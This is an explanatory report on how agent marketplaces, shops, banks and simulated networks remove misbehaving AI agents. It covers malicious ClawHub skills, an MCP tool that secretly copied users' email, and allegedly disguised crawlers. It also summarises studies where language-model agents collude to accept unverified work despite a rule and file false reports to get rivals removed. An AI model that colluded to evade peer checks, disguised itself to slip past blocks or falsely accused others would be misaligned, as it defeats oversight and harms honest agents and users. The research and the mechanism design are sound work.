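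There is some direct evidence that publishers returned under other names. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, describes offenders republishing the same skill under new titles or new authors. It doesn't report how often this happened or whether the offenders had been banned first.

Several of the known campaigns also shared a server. The skills from zaycv fetched their malware from it, as did 40 skills that OpenSourceMalware found the same month under two other accounts. In May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the server was still supplying malware to new skills. One operator may have been behind all these accounts, or several may have paid for the same criminal service. OpenSourceMalware considered both explanations for the two accounts it found.

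ClawHub began scanning new skills automatically after the first reports, but malicious ones still got through. Unit 42 identified five that remained available between February and May. Another security team had publicly described one of them in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Another, published on 17 May, used the same installation trick as more than 300 earlier skills but a different server and different malware. When Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts that published them.

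Such bans probably deter very little. A publisher who opens an account just to spread malware has no reputation to lose, so V_old is about equal to V_new. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) reports that ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old during the first large campaign. That wait is a mild form of dues, and a publisher could avoid it by registering spare accounts in advance. ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* allows for hidden listings, bans, cancelled access tokens and appeals, but doesn't explain how moderators would recognise a banned publisher with a new account.

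### Copies that outlive a removal

Removing a listing doesn't remove copies already installed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a campaign in July 2026 in which hosting platforms took down the malicious skills within twelve hours of learning about them. Copies remained in other repositories, on mirror sites, and on users' computers. An installed skill is a folder of files, and agents get no notice when the registry withdraws it. The publisher can therefore keep profiting from existing victims after losing the identity. The deterrence condition treats the gain from cheating as a one-time payment, so it understates what such a publisher earns.

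There seems to be no comparable count of removals for tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software, but the same problem has occurred there. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a tool for sending email, had started secretly copying users' messages to an outside address after fifteen harmless versions. Its developer then deleted the tool from the software registry npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

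### Deciding which skills to remove

ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, far too many for people to inspect closely. It shows the results of three automated scanners, but Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners often disagreed. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, while all three flagged only 446.

To see which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without knowing the scanners' verdicts. They decided which ones raised a concern serious enough for a human to look at, a broader category than malware.

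| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Fixed rules applied to the files | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

Xiong and Zhang could check only skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, so the rates describe a pool of 276 skills and may not hold for the whole registry. Still, automatic removal seems like a poor policy. If ClawHub deleted everything the language model flagged, about a third of the deletions would be mistakes, and nearly two in five of the concerning skills would stay up. In the running example, even a permanent ban deters only when the chance of detection is above about 56%. On their own, the other two scanners would have detection rates well below that.

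### Amazon and eBay block shopping agents

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse shops and make purchases for its user. Amazon barred Muse within days, calling it a safety risk, as Fielding (2026) reported in *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Amazon had first asked Meta to exclude its store from the service, but Meta refused.

According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon complained that Meta's agent, Muse, captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or who ran it. Meta had said that it keeps passwords in secure storage where the AI model can't see them. Both statements could be true, because Meta's system could enter a password without showing it to the model. Amazon's objection would then be to another company holding its customers' passwords at all.

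Kitson (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* that customers who try to use Muse on Amazon now get an automatic message about access by an unauthorised agent. Amazon can therefore recognise Muse at least some of the time, even though it complained that Muse doesn't identify itself.

eBay's position is less clear. Its user agreement already prohibited agents that place orders without human review, but Muse could still browse the site. Then one user, who had relied on Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale, found that it could no longer retrieve anything. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, describes what happened when journalists at The Verge tried similar searches. Muse sometimes sent them to other websites that had copied eBay's listings, and its access to eBay seemed to come and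 go. eBay said that it blocks unauthorised scraping but has no blanket ban on agents. It didn't explain why Muse had lost access.

The watch collector's agent had only been reading listings, so unless eBay counted this as scraping, it had broken no obvious rule. Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer selling on eBay, lost more in October. He was trying out an assistant called Instinct when more than twenty new listings quickly appeared on his account. eBay concluded that he had been hacked, so it removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026). Although eBay wasn't applying its rules on agents, the case shows how a company that can't identify an agent directly may judge by clues such as speed, and mistake a customer's own software for a hacker. Gazetteer SF also reports that some users have found workarounds for the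 blocks.

### Banks restrict agents that log in as customers

In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. In most cases a customer had given an agent their username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Bank executives feared that an agent with permission to buy things or move money would take steps the customer didn't want. Unnamed sources said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

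Many of the banks can't tell whether the customer directed an agent's actions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to distinguish one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that has broken into an account. Banks know who owns each account, so they don't face ClawHub's problem of disposable identities. In principle they could withdraw agent access only from customers whose agents misbehaved, but they can't do this reliably if they don't know when an agent is acting.

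Customers who only wanted an agent to watch their spending lose that service too. Most of the banks have allowed, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not act on it. They already allow this for budgeting apps such as Quicken. Read-only access makes misconduct less profitable, so the bank doesn't need as heavy a penalty to deter it. Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from leaking the customer's financial data.

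### Cloudflare and Perplexity

A dispute in August 2025 raised many of the same issues. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, keeps a list of verified bots that its customers can safely let in. It removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from the list and began blocking what it called Perplexity's undeclared crawlers.

Cloudflare's engineers had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, and used a file on each site to ask all bots to stay out. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their contents in detail. Cloudflare said that after a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came from software that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept changing its network address. It estimated that this software made 3–6 million requests a day.

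Perplexity replied that those requests came from BrowserBase, another company's automated browser service, and that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question acts for that user, unlike a crawler that collects pages in bulk.

Perplexity's first reply, if correct, would mean that Cloudflare had greatly overestimated the traffic, but it doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites. The second reply might explain this, because Cloudflare's engineers were users asking about those pages. The two companies disagreed about whether a rule written for crawlers also applies to an agent that visits a page at somebody's request. Amazon and Meta have a similar disagreement. Amazon's spokesman said that outside agents should respect a store's decision about whether to take part, while Muse acts for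 a customer who is allowed to shop there.

### Enforcing a norm or protecting a business

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether an agent could regain access by behaving differently. If Amazon objected only to Muse hiding its identity, it could admit agents that prove who sent them, for example by signing their requests with Web Bot Auth. But Apetrei says Amazon blocks outside agents from browsing or shopping entirely, and TechSpot reports that it is working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. It therefore seems that Muse could not regain access by changing its behavior.

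Amazon also has a financial reason to exclude agents, even harmless ones. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may ignore the sponsored listings that sellers pay for. Platforms that collect fees from offenders have the opposite incentive, to tolerate them. Amazon's security concern may still be valid, since it would probably have to deal with the angry customer if Muse misused a stored password.

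eBay comes out somewhere in between. It permits AI search and some agent-assisted browsing within its policies, which leaves room for a compliant agent. But it also says that it is selective about outside agents and is talking to potential partners, so access may depend on a business deal as well as on good behaviour. The banks have a better case that they are managing a risk, since most already offer or plan to offer a safer form of access. Cloudflare acted on specific conduct by a specific company. It also sells protection against unwanted bots, and Perplexity accused it of seeking publicity.

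Other shops have taken different approaches. Shopify has opened its catalogue of a billion listings to buying agents, and Target lets agents browse in some cases. The RealReal, which sells second-hand designer goods, updated its bot defences after The Verge found that Muse could keep items on hold by repeatedly adding them to a shopper's cart. A shop can also address this problem without blocking well-behaved agents, by limiting how long any cart can hold an item.

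### How a class ban changes the incentive to behave

A class ban removes the reward for honest conduct and also gives agents a reason to disguise themselves, because a shop can't block an agent it doesn't recognise. Punishing agents for identifying themselves makes it harder to establish the norm of open identification that Amazon says it wants.

A class ban can also weaken the deterrent against ordinary cheating. In the running example, an honest agent's future income is worth 90, a cheat gains 50, and a permanent ban with an 80% chance of detection means an expected loss of 72. Now suppose the marketplace bans every agent built on a certain model, and one such agent trades there in disguise. Each round, the marketplace has a 20% chance of recognising the agent and removing it for good, even if it has been honest. The next round's income is then worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times as much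 as the same income today, and the agent's whole future is worth

7.2 + 5.18 + 3.73 + … = 25.7.

The expected loss from cheating falls to 0.8 × 25.7, or about 21, much less than the 50 gained. Even a 5% chance of recognition each round would make cheating the better choice. An agent that expects the marketplace to remove it soon has little reason to protect its reputation, just like an operator who plans to leave.

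A class ban also changes which operators remain, because those who follow the marketplace's rules will withdraw their agents, while those willing to disguise theirs will stay. If the operators who stay are also more willing to cheat, the average disguised agent will behave worse than the average agent did before the ban, and the marketplace may conclude that the ban was right.

A ban on a company's agents can still influence the company. Meta can't take on a new identity just by opening a new account, and losing access to Amazon makes Muse less useful to its customers. If Amazon offered to admit Muse once it identified itself and stopped storing passwords, Meta would have a strong reason to comply. A permanent refusal gives Meta a reason to negotiate or look for another way in, but no reason to improve Muse's behavior.

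## Do AI agents expel the right members, and does removal change behaviour?

Amazon and eBay each decided alone which agents to shut out. A network can also let its members decide, and they may vote on removals or punish one another directly. In experiments with people, members voted out the least cooperative players, and the threat of expulsion kept nearly everyone else cooperating. Language-model agents have been less reliable. Some punished the most generous members, some hardly punished anyone, and some formed voting blocs around labels unrelated to conduct.

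### How people use the power to expel

Researchers often study cooperation with a public goods game. In each round, every player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and shares it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others contribute, which economists call free-riding.

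In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) ran this game with groups of 16 students for 15 rounds. Each student had 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar in the pot paid 0.20 to each of the 16. A contributed dollar therefore produced 3.20 for the group but returned only 0.20 to the contributor. Each student earned 32 a round if everyone contributed in full and 10 if nobody contributed.

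In the version with expulsion, players saw what each member contributed and could vote to remove anyone. Members were identified by fixed letters instead of names. A player who received votes from at least half of the current members spent the rest of the game in a second group, where they had half the income and could not vote. Each player who voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25. Unsuccessful votes were free and visible to everyone.

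| | Share of income contributed in round 1 | Later rounds | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | Below 20% in the last seven rounds | – |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90–94% until round 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second game | 95% | 100% in rounds 10–13 | 1.25 |

The contributions in the last three rows come only from players still in the original group. Average earnings were higher with expulsion than without it, even with the expelled players included.

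The groups expelled only the lowest contributor, sometimes together with the next-lowest. A few people voted to expel generous members, but never enough to succeed. Players who received some votes but stayed in the group tended to contribute more in the next round, so a failed vote served as a warning.

Expulsion was also a heavy penalty. If everyone else contributes in full, a player who contributes nothing for one round earns 40 instead of 32, a gain of 8. After expulsion, the player earns about 5 a round, because the second groups were too small for contributing to be profitable and most people in them soon stopped contributing. An expelled player therefore earns about 27 less in each remaining round. Even with one round left, the threat deters free-riding if the chance of expulsion is above 8/27, or about 30%.

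Contributions fell sharply in the final round, which had no expulsion vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues concluded that players had contributed mainly because they feared expulsion. Contributions fell much less in similar experiments that let players talk to each other, and the researchers suggest that relying on the threat of expulsion had kept their own players from learning to trust one another.

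A follow-up, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed only one expulsion vote, after round 5 of 15. In one version, participants could also vote after round 10 on whether to punish the members who remained. The threat of punishment raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

### Models that punish generous players

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether language models play such games as people do. The "level" in the title is how many steps ahead a player reasons about the others. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in groups of four. Each agent had 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token put in the pot paid 0.4 to each member.

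In one version, agents could punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each point of punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, this option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered them at every size.

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment for each token contributed |
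|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that agents who contributed more received more punishment. Three of the six models clearly showed this pattern, while the largest model mostly punished low contributors, as a cooperative group should. Teo treats the finding as tentative because the pattern also shifted with the wording of the instructions. The program that read the agents' answers counted any it couldn't interpret as zero punishment, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher.

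People who punish generous players are sometimes taking revenge on those who punished them earlier. Teo found almost no sign of revenge among the models. Two of the three models that targeted generous players began doing so in the first round, before anybody had punished anyone.

If agents like these could vote on expulsion, a harsher penalty might make conduct worse. Mistaken removals weaken the deterrent, as mistaken slashing does, and here they could even encourage free-riding. Suppose the group removes a free-rider with probability p and an honest contributor with probability f. When f is larger than p, free-riding makes an agent less likely to be expelled, and the more valuable membership is, the stronger the reason to free-ride.

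The models' contributions also showed little sign of depending on the future income that a ban would take away. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model that it was playing the final round, it contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested, whereas people usually contribute less in the final round. Teo notes that larger models in a 2026 benchmark by Affonso stopped cooperating in the last round, so more capable agents may respond to the threat of a ban more like people do.

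*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake et al., 2025) reports a better result for punishment. Its eight agents ate out in groups that split the bill, so ordering an expensive meal passed part of its cost on to the others. Punishment helped to establish a norm of ordering cheaply. But the researchers had assigned each agent a strategy, such as always ordering the cheap meal and punishing anyone who didn't. The experiment shows that punishment can work when it reaches the right agents, but it doesn't show whether agents would choose the right targets on their own.

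### Models that seldom punish at all

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to play under sanctions. Seven agents played for 15 rounds with 20 tokens a round. At the start of each round, they joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. The pot grew by 60% before the members shared it. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. The design follows an experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues.

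| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Near zero by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
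| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The reasoning models in the last five rows, which work through a problem at length before answering, all contributed less than the four conventional models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning led these models towards choices that were individually rational but bad for the group. For example, o1-mini often wrote in its explanations that contributing nothing would maximise its own earnings.

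The results for o3-mini fit that account less well, because its contributions rose as the researchers let it reason for longer. However, the researchers ran the high-effort setting only once, and o1-preview only once. At high effort, the agents earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, apparently because the punishments destroyed more tokens than the contributions created.

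There seems to be no direct replication with newer models. Teo cites related 2025 work by Li and Shirado, who also found more free-riding among reasoning models.

The conventional models kept contributions up almost entirely through rewards. Rewards may be enough among agents that already cooperate, and none of these models produced a free-rider for the others to deal with. But a marketplace will sometimes admit an agent whose operator has told it to cheat. If members seldom punish anyone, the chance of a ban in the deterrence condition is close to zero, so the threat of a ban will do little to deter the cheat, however much it would lose from one.

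### Voting blocs that follow labels

When agents do vote to expel each other, things other than conduct may influence their votes. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called Exclusion, in which 9 to 25 agents have to vote each other out until only a few remain. Removing an agent takes about two-thirds of the votes, and removed agents don't come back. No agent has done anything wrong, and agents gain nothing by keeping members of their own model family in the game.

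In some runs, the agents could see which model family each of the others belonged to. The researchers sorted agents into blocs based on which ones adopted one another's votes, then scored how closely the blocs matched the families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The score rose from between 0.02 and 0.08 when the agents couldn't see the families to between 0.55 and 0.76 when they could.

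The agents were following the labels themselves, not similarities between the models. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent carried a false one, the blocs followed the false labels almost as closely as they had the true ones. Arbitrary colours, such as teal and coral, also divided the agents. Seeing the true families also made groups of twelve 39% less likely to finish the game within the limit.

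The scores measure who voted with whom, but not whether blocs singled out agents from other families for removal. They also come from a game that gave agents no better reason to choose one target over another, and evidence of fraud might influence voters more than a label. Even so, the result is a reason not to show voters which model an accused agent runs on. A marketplace can leave that information off the ballot and still use it to trace a fault shared by many agents, as Hadfield and colleagues' proposed profiles would allow. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend a similar separation.

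### Exile laws in a fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own rules in a simulation called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. After each catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity.

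After fishing, any agent can propose a law written as a short computer program. The law might limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member. A test run shows the law's immediate effects, and the agents then vote. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force.

The agents consider exile here because food is short, not because a member has broken a norm. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56, which allows a sustainable catch of 28 a round, enough to feed exactly four agents. Removing any one agent, even one that had fished honestly, would reduce the group to the size the lake can feed.

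Rehm ran the simulation with eight models at three levels of scarcity. Of 2,171 proposed laws, 16.9% would have exiled an agent identified in a test run. The agents passed 1.6% of those, or about six, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. Another 4.5% of proposals would have exiled an agent only if a condition was met later, so no one was identified in their test runs. The agents passed 7.1% of these.

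That difference could have other causes, because the two kinds of law may have come up in different circumstances. Rehm therefore took one law from the simulation, varied only its details, and collected 2,382 usable votes.

| What the ballot showed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Removal now, with the agent named | 8.3% |
| Removal later, with a sentence naming the agent | 32.6% |
| Removal later, with nobody named | 54.7% |

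These figures are shares of individual votes, although Rehm describes them as the rates at which the law passes. If five agents voted independently at those rates, the law would pass about 0.5% of the time in the first case and 59% in the last.

Most agents voting on the delayed law had noticed that it would remove a member. About two-thirds mentioned the removal in their reasons, and 80% did when they saw the full program instead of a summary. Delay affected the vote more than anonymity did. In a further test, the law got 15% of the votes when the ballot said only that it would remove one agent immediately, without naming the agent. Naming the victim of a delayed removal made a large difference mainly when the victim was the voter.

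Voting against the exile of an innocent member may be the right decision, so this result doesn't show that AI agents are too lenient towards cheats. In a variation closer to a misconduct hearing, Rehm told some voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the exiled agent would die reduced it by only 10 points. The agents seem to take procedural rules seriously, but Rehm never had them vote on a guilty agent, so we don't know whether they would expel one given the evidence.

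Delay may help a network that wants to punish misconduct. Like Rehm's delayed law, a rule that any agent caught cheating will lose its account names nobody when members vote on it. Agents might adopt such a rule in advance more readily than they would vote to expel a particular cheat. This is a guess, since Rehm's law responded to a future shortage, not a future offence.

The votes were also easy to influence. Under the worst scarcity, 34% of agents accepted their own removal. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Operators write their agents' instructions, so a vote among agents may mostly reflect what their operators told them to care about.

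The simulation also shows that a group may have better options than removal. When Rehm started the worst-case community with 100 units in a shared treasury, proposals for exile almost disappeared. The share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. Letting the agents reason for longer raised the share by the same amount, but all eleven of those successes depended on removing a member.

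### Replacing one of two colluders

A ban may also fail to change how the remaining members behave. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examined this with pairs of agents that check each other's work. Each agent looks for bugs in a piece of code, and its partner then accepts or rejects the result. The rules allow an agent to accept only after it has seen its partner's complete log. Logs are at least 2,000 characters long and messages are limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything. But each correct verdict earns 10 points and the work is usually sound, so accepting earns more points than rejecting.

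Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both agents had accepted each other's unverified work in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and continued from it in several ways. In one, a new agent with no memory of the earlier episodes replaced one of the two agents.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward ended** | | | |
| Work accepted by the remaining colluder | 73% | 99% | 56% |
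| Work accepted by the newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward continued** | | | |
| Pairs colluding again within five episodes | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The same, when both agents were new | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Once the reward had ended, replacing one agent stopped the collusion because the newcomer always refused to take part, though the remaining colluder still broke the rule in most of its verdicts. While the reward continued, the newcomer also began by rejecting, but it soon learned that accepting was rewarded. Its partner was already accepting, so in two of the three models collusion returned much faster than it formed between two new agents. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model family.

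If a network removes an offender but still rewards the offence, the replacement may commit it too. Suppose a marketplace pays agents to review each other's work and, in practice, pays more to those that approve it. Banning one careless reviewer leaves the others with the same reason to be careless. The marketplace would do better to change how it pays and to check the reviewers who worked with the banned one.

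Ending the reward did not stop agents from accepting unverified work if the pair stayed together. After Cahyono told them that rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted it in 56% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna and nearly all episodes for the other two models. A penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance also had no significant effect, but this was a weak test of deterrence because the penalty only cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance. Adding a message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, while the other two models' rates stayed above 80%.

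Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in all three models, although erasing only part of the memory often didn't. Allowing complete logs through the channel also worked in all three, since the agents could then follow the rule and still earn the reward. When given deliberately faulty work to check, the agents accepted 2 of 135 pieces. They could follow the original rule only by rejecting sound work, so this "collusion" was partly a sensible response to a bad rule. Agents that collude to steal might not stop so easily.

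The importance of memory makes bans less effective, because an agent that returns under a new name usually keeps its memory. It is then in much the same position as the remaining colluder, with its old habits and a partner that knows nothing about them. Wiping the agent's memory would be more effective, but the network can't force an operator to do this.

### What happens when excluded members can return

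Few of these experiments let an excluded member come back. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' game, expulsion lasted until the end. The agents voted out in Exclusion also stayed out. Cahyono replaced agents without bringing the old ones back. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents move between the two groups every round, but nobody could expel them.

In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval (2020) studied human groups whose members could exclude someone for a shorter or longer time before that person rejoined. The groups excluded the least cooperative members and punished repeat offenders more severely. Longer exclusions made people more cooperative after they returned, but only when the group had not chosen the length. In an earlier version of the paper, Solda and Villeval (2018) report that people who returned sooner retaliated less, and that cooperation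 after a return also depended on what members thought the others had intended by the punishment. A network of agents might therefore do better with fixed suspensions than by voting on the length of each one, if agents or their operators react as these participants did.

These participants returned to the people who had excluded them, so the experiment tested suspension, not re-entry under a new name. There seems to be no published experiment in which language-model agents vote out a member that can then rejoin as a stranger. Sellers in Lei and colleagues' market could reset their identities but could not be expelled.

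In the human game, if an expelled player could rejoin the original group at once under a new letter, the player would lose nothing by being expelled and could gain 8 by free-riding in every round. If the player had to sit out one round first, the loss of 27 would be more than enough to deter free-riding whenever expulsion was likely. But the wait would be a form of dues that honest newcomers also had to bear, and each of them would lose 27 too.

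## Can the removal process be turned against honest agents?

When a network removes agents that other members report, a dishonest agent can get rid of an honest competitor by filing a false report. Ye and Steinhardt found that language models sometimes do this without being told to. The problem is worse when new identities are easy to create, because an operator whose reports no one believes anymore can file the next one under a new name.

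### Agents that report their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt simulated three competitive settings for up to 15 rounds each. In the first, 16 to 64 marketing agents post advertisements, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. In the second, 16 to 64 chatbots compete in pairs to answer a request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a lake that can hold 3,000 fish. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery collapses and the agents earn nothing more. The norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising rules. Any agent could report another and give a reason.

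The researchers made half the agents in each run "bad" in one of two ways. They trained some copies of the open model Qwen3-Next further (fine-tuning) on bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned advertising, chatbot competitions or fishing. They gave other copies instructions instead. One version told the agents to win at all costs, a second also hinted that reports could remove competitors, and a third explicitly told them to use reports that way.

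At first, the network removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents, and the network removed honest agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One marketing agent planned to report a rival with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

The same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real offenders in the fishery. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it, whereas in the other settings any competitor's removal helps. This difference suggests that the false reports were strategic. Agents instructed to win at all costs, however, filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents had been removed within three rounds.

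The exact share of false reports is uncertain because a language model decided whether each accused agent had broken a norm, and it missed 20–24% of the violators that a stronger model found in a sample. Some reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate. But the main pattern recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

### Five ways to handle a report

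Ye and Steinhardt compare the rule that removes every reported agent, which they call Naive, with four others. Under Checked, a small language model reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, and the network removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round. Backfire removes the reporter when the model rejects a report. This stops repeated false reports, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistaken report.

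RepVote gives each reporter a weight based on its record. If the model has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the weight is

**ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + f).**

Ye and Steinhardt set the prior values α and β to 2 and 1, which gives every agent a starting weight of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's weight to a suspicion score for the accused. When the score reaches 2/3, the language model checks the accused, the network updates the weights of everyone who reported it, and the score returns to zero. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, but a report from a discredited agent triggers one only when combined with other reports.

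An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true and false reports. As long as no more than a third of its reports are false, it keeps at least its starting weight. EscRepVote makes each false report count for more than the last:

**ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + k × f(f + 1)/2).**

When the penalty factor k is 3, the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. An agent that wanted to keep its starting weight could file 100 false reports out of 300 under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote.

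The researchers scored each mechanism by plotting the share of violators it had removed against the share of honest agents it had removed as the rounds passed. They then divided the area under that curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better.

| Setting and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
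| **Marketing** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Given a hint about reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| **Chatbots** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Given a hint about reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
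| Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| **Fishing** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Given a hint about reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 cases, and missed second place in the other by 0.01. Backfire did best wherever the researchers had told bad agents to abuse reports, because those agents filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. But Backfire did worse than chance against fine-tuned chatbots. EscRepVote would be safer for a network whose operators don't know what kind of agents it will face.

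However, small differences in the table mean little. In a separate series with half as many runs per configuration, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against fine-tuned marketing agents instead of 2.76. All the mechanisms except Naive relied on a very small checking model with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers considered large models too expensive, but a better model would presumably make fewer mistakes.

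### A new identity clears a reporter's record

Under EscRepVote, one false report cuts the weight of an agent with no record from 2/3 to 2/(3 + 3), or 1/3. A second cuts it to 2/(3 + 9), or 1/6. The table shows how many upheld reports the agent would then need to get back to 2/3.

| False reports filed | Weight under RepVote | Upheld reports needed | Weight under EscRepVote | Upheld reports needed |
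|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 4 | 1/6 | 18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 6 | 2/21 | 36 |

A new identity would restore the weight to 2/3 immediately. In the running example, where an identity costs 1, getting one is probably much easier than finding and reporting 18 real violations. Removed agents never return and no new agents join in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, so the effect of re-entry has to be deduced from the formulas.

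An operator who uses each identity for a single false report never builds up a bad record, so every report carries full weight and triggers a check. Against such an operator, EscRepVote protects honest agents no better than Checked does, although an honest agent that keeps its identity still loses weight for its own mistakes. Re-entry distorts Backfire even more, because a false reporter forfeits an identity worth 1, while an honest agent that makes a mistake forfeits its customers and its record.

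### Many reports from one operator

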